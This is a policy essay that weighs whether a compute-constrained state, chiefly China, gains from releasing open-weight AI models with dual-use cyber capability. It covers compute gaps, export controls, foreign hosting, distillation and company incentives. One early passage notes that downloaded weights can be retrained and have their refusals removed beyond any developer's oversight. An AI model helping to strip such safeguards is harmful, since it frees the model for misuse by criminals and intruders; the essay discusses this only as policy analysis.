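# Does a State with Less Compute Gain from Spreading Dual-Use AI?

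## Compute, open weights and dual-use AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) models take a great deal of computing power, or *compute*, to build and run. The United States has most of the world's supply. China has far less, yet Chinese companies build models close to the strongest in the world and let anyone download them. Part of the reason is that releasing models this way can help a state that cannot buy or make enough chips. Outside developers can improve its models, it can win users abroad, and its own chipmakers gain software to design for. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains Beijing's support for the practice by these benefits.

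A *compute-constrained state* has much less AI compute than its main rivals, because of export controls, cost or a lack of chip production. It is far from obvious that such a state gains from *diffusion*, the spread of a capability to many actors. A model that is good at repairing software is also good at finding the flaws an intruder needs, and once its files are public, criminals and foreign intelligence services can use it on the same terms as schools and hospitals. A rival with many more chips can also run many more copies of the model than the state that released it. China is the main case because it is the only compute-constrained state whose models come near the frontier. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability reached at the time.

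### Training, inference and release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a developer's chips adjust those numbers over trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, until the model predicts the text well. The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters active for each token times the number of tokens. A model with 80 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would take about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. Many Chinese developers reduce the number of active parameters by using a mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of a large network works on any one token.

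Inference is running a finished model to answer queries or carry out tasks. One answer takes almost no compute compared with training, but the total grows with every user and every hour of work, so a developer can have an excellent model and still lack the chips to serve it widely. The two stages of inference also strain hardware differently. Reading the prompt is mostly arithmetic, while writing the answer requires the chip to fetch the weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed is often the limit.

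A developer can offer a model in two ways. With *hosted access*, the weights stay on the provider's servers and customers send queries over the internet, so the provider can monitor use, refuse requests, close an account or withdraw the model. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. The training data and code may well stay secret, so "open weight" does not mean "open source". Many companies do both. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025, has released every model since then under a permissive license and earns nothing when a firm runs one on its own machines. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* infers from leaked minutes of an investor meeting that DeepSeek's business revenue must come from customers who pay for hosted access.

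A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, because each download is a complete copy that works without further contact with the developer. Users can retrain the copy, remove its refusals and pass it on, and after that, as Cheung and Wang put it, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where the files went. A license that forbids a use cannot prevent it, and if the developer later publishes a safer version, nobody has to install it. Gu Lingyun of Beijing University raised the same worry in May 2026 at a roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court.

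Abilities can also spread without published weights. Through *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the answers of another, usually stronger one, so a developer with few chips can acquire some of what its rival paid to produce. US companies including Anthropic have accused Chinese rivals of trying to replicate their systems. Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions if Washington concludes that Chinese firms distilled American models without authorization.

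### Why cyber capability is dual-use

A *dual-use capability* can be used for both civilian or defensive purposes and harmful or military ones. Cybersecurity is the clearest example in AI because attack and defense share most of their steps. A defender looks for a mistake in the code, works out whether someone could exploit it, often by writing a trial attack, and then repairs it. An attacker does the same work up to the repair. A developer therefore cannot simply train the harmful capability out of a model, because a model that fails to recognize exploitable flaws is of little use to defenders.

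The two sides differ mostly in how much time they need and how many machines they must reach. A defender must write a fix and get every affected organization to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine that still lacks it. But a defender who finds the flaw first can fix it everywhere. The *offense-defense balance* is how much harm a given capability lets attackers do compared with how much it lets defenders prevent.

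Withholding a model can also hurt defenders. One security researcher, quoted anonymously in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, uses frontier models to track how abilities such as vulnerability discovery are developing. He worries that restrictions on the best American systems could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate what comes next as Chinese models improve. The usual compromise is *staged access*, in which the developer gives a model first to selected defenders and only later, or never, to the public. Staged access depends on hosting the model or controlling its files very closely, because an open release makes the model available to everyone at once.

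### The size of the compute gap

The best-known figure comes from a remark attributed to Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, in the minutes of a May 2026 meeting with investors. The minutes leaked in July, and neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed them when the business outlet Yicai, which saw them, published its report. Cheung and Wang take Liang to have said that China has only 5% of US compute. Yicai applied the fraction to DeepSeek rather than to China. According to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, the company achieved comparable results with around one-twentieth of the computing power of leading US companies.

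Epoch AI, a research organization, provides better grounded figures. It estimates chip ownership from sales, customs records, company disclosures and satellite images. Its common unit is the H100-equivalent, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak operations per second at 8-bit precision divided by those of Nvidia's H100. Three Epoch AI sources are used here. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts who owns the leading chips, *Geopolitics of AI* collects its estimates of where chips end up, and *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Chinese data center in Inner Mongolia. The table lists these figures alongside estimates of chip output and spending.

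| What the figure compares | China | United States | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute acquired since 2022 | About 10%, including Chinese-made chips | 72% | October 2026 | Estimate, Epoch AI |
| Share of leading AI chips by owner | Just over 5% | Over 70% for five companies alone | End of 2025 | Estimate, Epoch AI |
| Share of world GPU cluster performance | 15% | About three-quarters | May 2025 | Estimate, Epoch AI |
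| One large data center | Horinger: 81,000 H100-equivalents | Colossus 2: about 14 times as much | November 2026 | Estimates, Epoch AI and Epoch AI |
| Output of the leading chip designer | Huawei: 880,000 H100-equivalents | Nvidia: 23 million | 2026, whole year | Estimate, Epoch AI |
| AI spending by the largest technology companies | Under $40 billion | At least $350 billion for four companies | 2025 | US congressional commission, via Cheung and Wang |

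The first row gives China about 14% of the American total, nearly three times Liang's 5% if his figure is read as a national comparison. The ownership row gives about 7%, excluding chips that reached China illegally. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share of the world total from 5% to roughly 8%. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". So 5% of US compute is probably too low for the country as a whole, but China's share is small on any of these counts, and the output row suggests that domestic production will not raise it quickly.

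Public information on the size of single training runs is clearer for China than for the United States. ChinaTalk (2026) reported in October 2026 that Epoch estimates the largest Chinese runs at roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP, and no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶. A US executive order used 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold in 2023, and China's commerce ministry adopted it in Announcement 48, its October 16, 2026 notice proposing export controls on advanced AI technologies, including some model weights. For the American side, there is a comparison of model sizes in the leaked minutes, which put today's largest models at about 800 billion active parameters and China's most advanced at tens of billions. If both sides trained on the same 40 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb would put an 800-billion-parameter run near 2×10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the Chinese maximum. This calculation is an illustration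 based on a remark in the minutes, not an estimate for any named model.

Liang's other much-repeated figure, that four Huawei chips do the work of one from Nvidia, came from an example. Xataka's *Cuatro chips de Huawei por uno de Nvidia* reports him saying that DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 to train a model with 800 billion active parameters. He did not explain how he made the comparison, and OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* likens it to comparing two cars without saying whether the test took place in a city or on a racetrack. The ratio does depend on what is measured. In Epoch AI's comparison of specifications, Nvidia's B300 leads Huawei's 950 by 6.75 to one in peak low-precision arithmetic, but leads the better-equipped version, the 950DT, by only two to one in memory bandwidth. Four to one falls between these and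 is a reasonable rough figure, though Nvidia's more mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

Money, as well as chips, limits what Chinese companies can train. According to Zhang, Liang said just after DeepSeek had raised more than $7 billion that spending all of it on compute would still not pay for training a model at the largest American scale. The spending gap in the table also suggests that Chinese companies would still have to find the money if every export control were lifted.

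### US chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licenses for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment that makes them. A year later it extended the rules to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, required licenses worldwide for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The government rescinded it that May, two days before it was due to take effect, as Cheung and Wang recount. Tighter controls on the H20, another of Nvidia's slower chips, led to a pause in the company's official exports to China, but by April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia was preparing to export the stronger H200. The Council on Foreign Relations opposes that loosening, arguing that three million H200s in 2026 would give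 China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Limits on chipmaking equipment work more slowly and may last longer. Epoch AI expects China's leading foundry to remain at about the 5-nanometer class until at least the end of the decade because it lacks advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Meanwhile, shortages of high-bandwidth memory limit Huawei's output. Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centers abroad, which Epoch AI described in April 2026 as generally lawful, subject to restrictions on end use and sanctions screening. A US rule on remote access to chips followed in November 2026.

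### The capability gap

Observers measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months. A developer that is behind can copy proven methods, distill other developers' models, and save compute through better engineering. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in almost 2.8 million chip-hours, at a cost of about $5.6 million. That figure covers the final run but not the research and trial runs before it. With such results, a country can be far behind in chips and still have a best model that is fairly close to the leader's. But they don't increase the number of copies it can run or the number of experiments its researchers can try at once.

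Estimates of the lag vary widely. Axios reports that Stanford's AI Index found Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality, while David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, put the US lead at six to nine months. Reports of Liang's own estimate also differ. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports that he put China's industry six to 18 months behind, Zhang that he put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies, and Cheung and Wang that he put the country two years behind. Liang was speaking to investors about a company that needed chips, so he had some reason to stress the benefits of more compute. But it would be odd to invent a lag of a year or more while seeking investors' money, and his admission deserves more weight than a ranking on public tests.

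Those rankings cover only what companies have released. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may be widening, because American companies hold strong unreleased models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that China may also have very good private models. Tang's claim fits the compute figures better, since whoever has more chips can build more unreleased models, but neither man offers a measurement. A general lag in months also doesn't show how far open models trail on cyber tasks, which is the lag that matters most for dual-use release.

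## The case that a state short of compute gains from open release

Supporters of open release argue that secrecy is less valuable to a state with fewer chips. If the state cannot serve its best model to the world, it gains little by keeping the model secret, but by publishing it the state can benefit from chips, engineers and customers that it lacks. Open release could help such a state in six ways. The evidence is much better for some than for others, and most would work with a cheap general model that is not especially good at hacking.

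### Foreign hosts supply the chips

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026. Three days later it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot published the weights on July 27, and by July 30 an American hosting company, Fireworks AI, was serving K3 to customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports.

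Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that by publishing weights "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. The developer pays for training once, and each host then buys its own chips and electricity. The model reaches users the developer could never have served. Chan adds that limited compute makes this strategy more attractive to Chinese companies but doesn't fully explain why they use it.

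Hosts matter more as models grow. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, well above the tens of billions that the leaked DeepSeek minutes gave in May for China's most advanced models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the files at 1.56 terabytes. Holding the weights alone would take 20 Nvidia H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Digital Trends, in *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, therefore expects cloud providers and large companies to be the first to offer K3 at scale.

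Moonshot also wants to be paid when other companies host K3. Its license requires any business that sells access to language models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement before using K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, citing three people familiar with the talks, reports that in August the company was in early talks with the three firms and was asking for up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on their clouds. It had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. Moonshot does not seem to have lost its own customers to these hosts. Its revenue from paid access to the model had reportedly tripled since the release, according to Sharma (2026), *Open-Weight Diplomacy*.

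But foreign hosts only help with inference. Microsoft can run K3 on its own chips, but that doesn't give Moonshot compute to train K4. The US rule on remote access to chips, in force since November 19, 2026, requires licenses to sell large amounts of computing on advanced American chips at sites abroad, with a threshold equivalent to about 750 H100s. Moonshot rents much of its compute and prefers foreign suppliers. It fears that the rule will lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, which would delay K4 until about mid-2027, according to a Reuters report relayed in *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026). Revenue from hosts could pay for more training only if someone is allowed to sell Moonshot the chips.

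*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a discussion document from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research center, rejects a shortage of inference chips as the main reason Chinese companies release models openly. It cites idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers and notes that Alibaba, which has the country's largest cloud, publishes the most models. Both points have some force. Data centers in the inland provinces with cheap power ran at only 20 to 30% of capacity in 2025. But Alibaba has kept its large Qwen3-Max model closed, and a source told Reuters that compute inside China could not replace what Moonshot stood to lose abroad, so the idle machines are evidently of limited use to a company like Moonshot. The objection also concerns companies' motives, and foreign hosting can benefit China even if no company released a model for that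 reason.

None of this requires dual-use capability. Cloud customers mostly want help with programming and office work, and K3 attracted them despite its weak cybersecurity results.

### Outside developers add to the model

Publishing weights also lets people outside the developer's staff work on the model. They can retrain it for a narrow task, compress it to run on cheaper machines, or write software that makes it faster. If they publish their results, the developer and others in its country can use them without using compute to repeat the experiments. Cheung and Wang see this as a way to compensate in software for a lack of hardware.

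So far the best examples come from Chinese companies using each other's work. The most downloaded model in late 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, was a small one that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had made to caption videos. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that ByteDance built it by retraining a model from its competitor Alibaba. DeepSeek trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models to reason like its own R1 model, and claims that the result can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. Both ByteDance and DeepSeek skipped the most expensive stage of training by starting from Alibaba's models. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese developer 01.AI, compares the arrangement to a study group whose members build on each other's public releases.

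Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, claims a smaller benefit from open release. In an interview that Kotasthane and colleagues quote, he said that releasing weights does not help improve the base model, the general model from which developers make specialized ones. He saw the benefit in finding customers. A startup could, for instance, train a legal assistant on top of Moonshot's K2 with its own tools. If he is right, outsiders extend what a model can do but do not help build the next frontier model. Ideas probably transfer between developers better than retrained weights do. Moonshot published K3 with a 47-page technical report and parts of the software it runs on, and a rival laboratory can learn more from those than from a large number of specialized models.

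The state with less compute gains here only if it takes more from the shared pool of open work than it contributes, or if its rivals contribute a lot. That condition held in 2023 and 2024, when Meta was publishing its Llama models. Meta has since moved toward closed models, and Luong cites reports that it did so partly because Chinese laboratories, especially DeepSeek, had used Llama to speed up their own work. American companies can also take from Chinese releases, and they have more chips to exploit what they find.

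This mechanism also works with cheap general models. Building a video captioner or a legal assistant requires a good base model, but not one that can break into a network.

### Domestic chipmakers get a target

A new AI chip is of little use without software that translates a model's calculations into instructions the chip can carry out efficiently. Programmers have built on Nvidia's version, CUDA, for years, and customers stay with Nvidia partly because leaving means rewriting their code. A Chinese chipmaker cannot easily persuade the world's programmers to write for an unfamiliar chip. But if a popular model's weights are public, the chipmaker's own engineers can run the model, find which operations are slow, and speed them up. Buyers then know that the model they already use will work on the new chip.

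DeepSeek went further in August 2025, releasing a model that used an unfamiliar number format, which the company said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. A chip with circuits for a given format can process numbers in that format faster, so the model gave Chinese chip designers a specification to build toward. According to Sharma, eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's next major model running on their products the day it was released in spring 2026.

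That example supports the case for open release less than it appears to. Eight companies could hardly have adapted a large model within hours of its publication, so DeepSeek had probably given them the files or the specifications beforehand. A developer can do that under a confidentiality agreement without ever publishing the model. But publication makes every organization that builds on a DeepSeek model a possible customer for a chip that runs it well, and it spares small chipmakers from negotiating for access.

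The lock-in is weak for now. Sharma estimates that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, so no customer has to buy from Huawei to use DeepSeek. Better software also doesn't fix Huawei's memory shortage. But American restrictions may strengthen the lock-in. Moonshot, faced with losing its rented Nvidia chips, plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. Any work it does to make that possible will help the next developer in the same position.

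Chips perform the same arithmetic whatever a model is good at, so the chipmakers do not need one with dual-use abilities.

### Free models lower what rivals can charge

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. A company that sells ink therefore has reason to make printers a *commodity*, a good that many suppliers offer at close to cost. Business writers call this strategy "commoditize your complement". For Alibaba, AI models are a complement to cloud computing. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that free models increase demand for the training and inference it sells. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% year on year in the quarter to September 2025, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of that growth to developers who build on its Qwen models and rent its machines to do so.

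The complements are larger on a national scale. Kotasthane and colleagues note that China controls more than 80% of every stage of solar panel manufacturing, and that wider use of AI anywhere increases demand for energy and data centers.

The same strategy hurts anyone whose main product is the model. Peter Burns makes a strong version of this argument in *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*, an opinion piece that the Irregular Warfare Initiative published without its standard editorial review. American laboratories borrow and raise money to train models, and they expect to recover the money by selling tokens for more than they cost to produce. A free model of equal quality removes that margin. Investors then stop paying for the next round of training, and the American lead shrinks.

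Some invented numbers illustrate how sensitive the margin is. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion developing a model and sells 500 trillion tokens at $10 per million, with a serving cost of $4 per million. A hosting company then offers an open-weight model of similar quality, which it paid nothing to develop, for $5 per million.

| Case (illustration) | Price per million tokens | Tokens sold | Margin over serving cost | Left after development |
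|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open competitor | $10 | 500 trillion | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion profit |
| The laboratory matches the host's price | $5 | 500 trillion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion loss |
| The laboratory keeps its price and loses 70% of sales | $10 | 150 trillion | $0.9 billion | $1.1 billion loss |

The laboratory breaks even at $8, so a price cut of only a fifth eliminates its profit. At $5 it would have to sell four times as many tokens to recover its costs. The host still profits at that price because it pays only the $4 serving cost. Francis (2026), in an essay for Palladium magazine, says that research and training can account for more than half of the compute costs at major laboratories. A company that hosts open models avoids those costs.

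Actual prices do show a gap. Luong reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, using a weighted average of input and output prices, although both had the same score on a composite index of capability. K3 costs considerably more than its predecessor, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Burns gives a price of up to $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable 5. Prices per token can be misleading, because one model may need more tokens than another to finish the same job. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes K3 as only slightly cheaper than its Western competitors.

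Moonshot's license also limits the price war by raising hosts' costs. In the illustration, a host that owed 30% of its revenue to the developer would lose money at $5 and have to charge at least $5.71. The more a Chinese developer earns from foreign hosts, the less its model undercuts American prices, so a state cannot get the full benefit of both the revenue and the lower prices.

Burns's conclusion goes well beyond this evidence. Kotasthane and colleagues find that American laboratories still have considerable pricing power, since many businesses pay a premium for the newest closed models. Lower prices may also enlarge the market. And the mechanism works only while customers fund the development of the most capable models. Francis, who largely agrees with Burns about the threat, proposes that the US government pay to train these models and keep their full abilities for itself and its partners.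 Chinese releases could then ruin the laboratories' commercial business without reducing the US military lead.

For the most part, this mechanism requires only general ability, especially in programming, where open models take sales from closed ones. Cybersecurity may be an exception. If the US government withholds the best American models from foreign customers because of their cybersecurity capabilities, an open model with similar capabilities could win those customers. A state that wanted their business would then have a commercial reason to spread dual-use capability.

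### Adopting countries take on the supplier's standards

In a June 2026 article translated by Cheung and Wang, Zhang Huibin, of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Lei describe open models as a public good. They expect countries that adopt such a model to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

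A ministry that downloads a Chinese model because it is free must train staff to run it, connect it to its own records and test whether its answers are acceptable. It will probably use the supplier's tools and tests for this work, since they already fit the model. All of this makes changing suppliers more expensive. When an international body later chooses among competing standards, the country has a practical reason to favor the one it already uses.

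China has built an institution around this kind of assistance. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed on as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in the city. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare the organization to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up in the previous decade, except that the new organization mainly offers access to models rather than loans. It can provide this access quickly because members can already download the models.

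Sharma finds a precedent in telecommunications. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network, without the demands for economic liberalization that came with Western money. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. Ethiopia also gave up so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Physical network equipment is expensive to replace. In the United States, Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, and the approved costs have since risen to $4.98 billion.

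Countries can switch away from model weights much more easily. Sharma calls today's dependency shallow, because a ministry can retrain on an American model within months. Several of Southeast Asia's leading regional models deliberately mix Chinese and American bases. An adopting country depends mainly on the next release. That gives Beijing influence only if it can credibly threaten to withhold future models, and withholding them would give customers a reason to look elsewhere. American pressure also matters. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, and withdrew the announcement within a day.

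Joining an organization in Shanghai is also a much smaller step than adopting Chinese technical standards. The 29 signatures show that governments want what China is offering, but it will take years to learn whether Zhang is right about the rest. The dependence he describes would come from using AI for translation, tax records and schoolwork. General models are sufficient for these tasks, and a ministry has little use for a model that can write cyberattacks.

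### Deployment in industry yields data

The "two loops" of Luong's title are a digital loop, which is the exchange among developers described above, and a physical one. In the physical loop, a factory adapts an open model to a task such as inspecting parts. Using the model produces data that isn't available on the internet, and engineers use that data to improve the model until it can handle more demanding work. Luong argues that American export controls target only the digital loop, because they restrict the chips for training large models, while a factory needs a small model on modest hardware. She cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models cost a tenth to a thirtieth as much as the largest ones for the routine tasks that make up most automated work.

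Her example is a factory in Guangdong where an AI system checks quality using images from high-definition cameras. The system has cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saves more than one million renminbi (about $140,000) a year.

The factory shows that automated inspection can pay for itself, but not that data from the cameras improved any model outside the building. That step is the weak point of the physical loop, because an open model sends nothing back to its developer and a manufacturer has good reason to keep its production data from competitors. Tang Jie of Zhipu wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data remained "fragmented and scattered". Beijing has tried to change this with a national registry for public data and accounting rules that let companies list data as an asset. China may well have an advantage in industrial data because it has so many factories, but Luong's evidence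 is mostly about the conditions for such an advantage.

The physical loop also doesn't depend on giving models to foreigners. China could keep its models at home and still use them in every factory in Guangdong. Of the six mechanisms, this one needs dual-use capability least, since a small vision model that recognizes a cracked part doesn't help an intruder.

### The security cost of publishing

If these benefits come almost entirely from general models, a state could in principle publish those and withhold anything dangerous. How long it can do so depends on whether general and dangerous capabilities can be kept separate, which is hardest in programming, one of the main things customers want. K3's results suggest that a model can be strong in general work and weak in cybersecurity for a while. It scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, yet an independent British test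 found its cyber capabilities far behind those of frontier models, as The Decoder reports. Francis had described K3 as about as powerful as Fable, which the US government had restricted for a time because of its possible use as a cyber weapon. The British result indicates that this comparison was wrong about cyber capabilities, the reason for the restriction.

Some Chinese developers still think that open release poses little security risk to China. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the compute to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the one country with enough compute, the United States, already has stronger models. This argument is serious for hostile states but weaker for criminals, who may need only one successful intrusion. It is also hard to reconcile with the first benefit of open release. If foreign hosts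 make K3 available to anyone with a credit card, a lack of chips no longer stops people from using it. Hosts can monitor their customers, which helps, but neither Moonshot nor Beijing chooses the hosts.

### How widely Chinese models have spread

Most of the six mechanisms require many people outside the developer to use its models. Whether that many do depends on how one measures use.

| Measure | Figure | Date | Reported by |
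|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open models' share of use, in a study by OpenRouter of 100 trillion tokens | From 1.2% to nearly 30% | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Kotasthane and colleagues |
| Chinese models among the ten most downloaded on Hugging Face | Seven | November to December 2025 | Luong |
| Models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen | Over 100,000 | End of 2025 | Luong |
| The same count | Over 200,000 | July 2026 | Kotasthane and colleagues |
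| US models' share of visits to language-model websites | 93% | August 2025 | Luong, from RAND |
| Monthly website visits | ChatGPT 5.7 billion, DeepSeek 451 million | December 2025 | Luong |

OpenRouter, which passes developers' queries to whichever model they choose, attracts people who like to compare prices. Its figures exclude businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Download counts overstate use because they include automated downloads and copies that nobody runs. Website visits understate it, since they miss every model that a company hosts for itself or builds into a product. For example, Airbnb's customer service chatbot runs on Alibaba's Qwen, but its users never visit Alibaba's website.

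So Chinese models have become a common starting point for developers, while the public still overwhelmingly uses American products. Use by developers is enough for outsiders to improve the models and for technical standards to spread, because both happen through developers. These figures offer less support for Burns's claim that free models are about to wipe out American revenue, although they predate K3 and the programming tools that have since become an important source of income.

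### The Takshashila Institution's five explanations

Kotasthane and colleagues ask why China gives its models away and offer five explanations, which they regard as compatible.

One explanation for open release is that the models being given away cost less to train than they seem to. DeepSeek reported that training R1 cost $294,000, and Lee says Chinese companies spend less than a tenth of what the top American companies do on training. They keep costs low through distillation, efficient design and shared work. But the R1 figure leaves out the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on, and Kotasthane and colleagues put the cost of a frontier open model in 2026 at around $200 million. A second explanation is prestige. R1's release in January 2025 set off a fall of roughly $1 trillion in the value of technology stocks, which gave Beijing strong reason to encourage more such releases.

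The third explanation from Kotasthane and colleagues is that open release undercuts American prices. The fourth is that China can absorb the expense, because capital controls keep household savings in state-dominated banks that lend cheaply to favored industries. Provincial governments also issue vouchers that cover 20 to 50% of the cloud costs of training. The result resembles the solar panel industry, with too many producers and collapsing prices. In the fifth explanation, which they call the infrastructure play, free models create demand for Chinese cloud services, energy equipment and construction.

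The gains from open release are prestige, lower American prices and demand for infrastructure. Cheap training and ample funding explain only why a state can afford release, and they rest on opposite assumptions about how much it costs. Kotasthane and colleagues conclude that China has more reasons for openness than it needs, so its openness should continue even if any one of them no longer applies.

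They still expect Beijing to restrict open releases once three conditions are met: the market has shrunk to between five and eight large companies, foreign developers have become tied to Chinese clouds, and other countries' open models keep prices down without further Chinese releases. They predicted that the first restrictions would probably appear in late 2028. Announcement 48 came about two years earlier, before the second and third conditions had been met. Security evidently mattered more, or sooner, than one would expect from a model based mainly on commercial advantage.

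The milder restrictions that Kotasthane and colleagues foresee would preserve much of the benefit of open release. If developers published each model six months after offering it through their own servers, outsiders could still adapt it, chipmakers could tune their products to it, and foreign ministries could build on it. Downward pressure on American prices would weaken most, because customers who pay for the newest model are paying to have it six months earlier.

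## The case that companies, not governments, drive open release

China may gain from open release, but companies decide whether to publish, and each gets only part of the national benefit. DeepSeek earns nothing when a Huawei chip sells better, and Moonshot has no stake in whose technical standards a foreign ministry adopts. Yet a company with few chips, a little-known brand and foreign customers who distrust it may have enough reasons of its own to publish. If so, the releases can be explained without a state strategy. *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China to open* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) describes openness as the way private companies adapted to hardware limits, and denies that it came from "some grand strategy".

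### Companies that could not sell abroad

Zhipu, which does business abroad as Z.ai, has been the most candid about why it releases its models openly. It kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed course after DeepSeek published R1. Zixuan Li, its director of product, says in ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook* that "you need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," and that R1 showed the company it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from hosted access.

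His other reason was trust. American businesses want their data stored in the United States, so they "just don't accept your API", the connection through which a customer's software sends queries to a hosted model. But the same businesses might run a Zhipu model through an American host or on their own chips. Zhipu had little prospect of earning American revenue, so it gave up little of it by publishing its models.

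Fame in the United States also helps Zhipu sell in China. Li says that Chinese technology media follow what American researchers and executives write about models, and that Chinese businesses consider a supplier's reputation abroad. Other startups have similar motives. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that attention helps them find investors and staff, and that with few chips they struggle to serve users while training the next model.

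Competition then pushed companies that had preferred closed models to release theirs openly. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of proprietary models, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the release partly to the success of rivals' free models.

Because Zhipu publishes its models, customers ask why they should pay for its service when they can run the models themselves. Li answers that the service offers faster output, added tools such as search, and a coding subscription that spares users from counting tokens. In an interview with AI Proem, a newsletter, he said that Alibaba and ByteDance have cloud services to sell, "but we don't". Some Chinese organizations refuse to send data even to a domestic supplier, and Li says that companies other than DeepSeek install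 DeepSeek's models for them.

Li had a product to promote, and any company might say, as he did, that contributing to research is its top priority. His remark about the API is more credible because he was admitting a commercial weakness. It also fits the order of events, since Zhipu first tried selling a closed flagship.

### Companies with clouds of their own

ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed. Li believes the company dominates the Chinese market for hosted access, so publishing the models would put that business at risk.

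Alibaba has alternated between withholding and publishing the weights of its larger models. Besides Qwen3-Max, it withheld the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max while publishing smaller models, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. It also began charging for its coding tool. With Qwen 3.8, it again published the weights of a Max model and, like Moonshot, sought a share of revenue from outside hosts.

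Webster thinks Alibaba held back its top Qwen 3.6 model because its large cloud business can serve many users and gains when they buy other services. Kotasthane and colleagues use the same cloud business to explain why Alibaba publishes so much. Both can be right, since free small models may attract developers who later pay for the best one. But since a cloud business can explain either choice, it is a poor predictor of what a company will release. The revenue the company expects to lose by publishing is a better one. ByteDance had a lot of revenue to lose, while Zhipu had very little, at least abroad. Alibaba's expected loss probably fell once it saw a chance to charge the companies that host its models.

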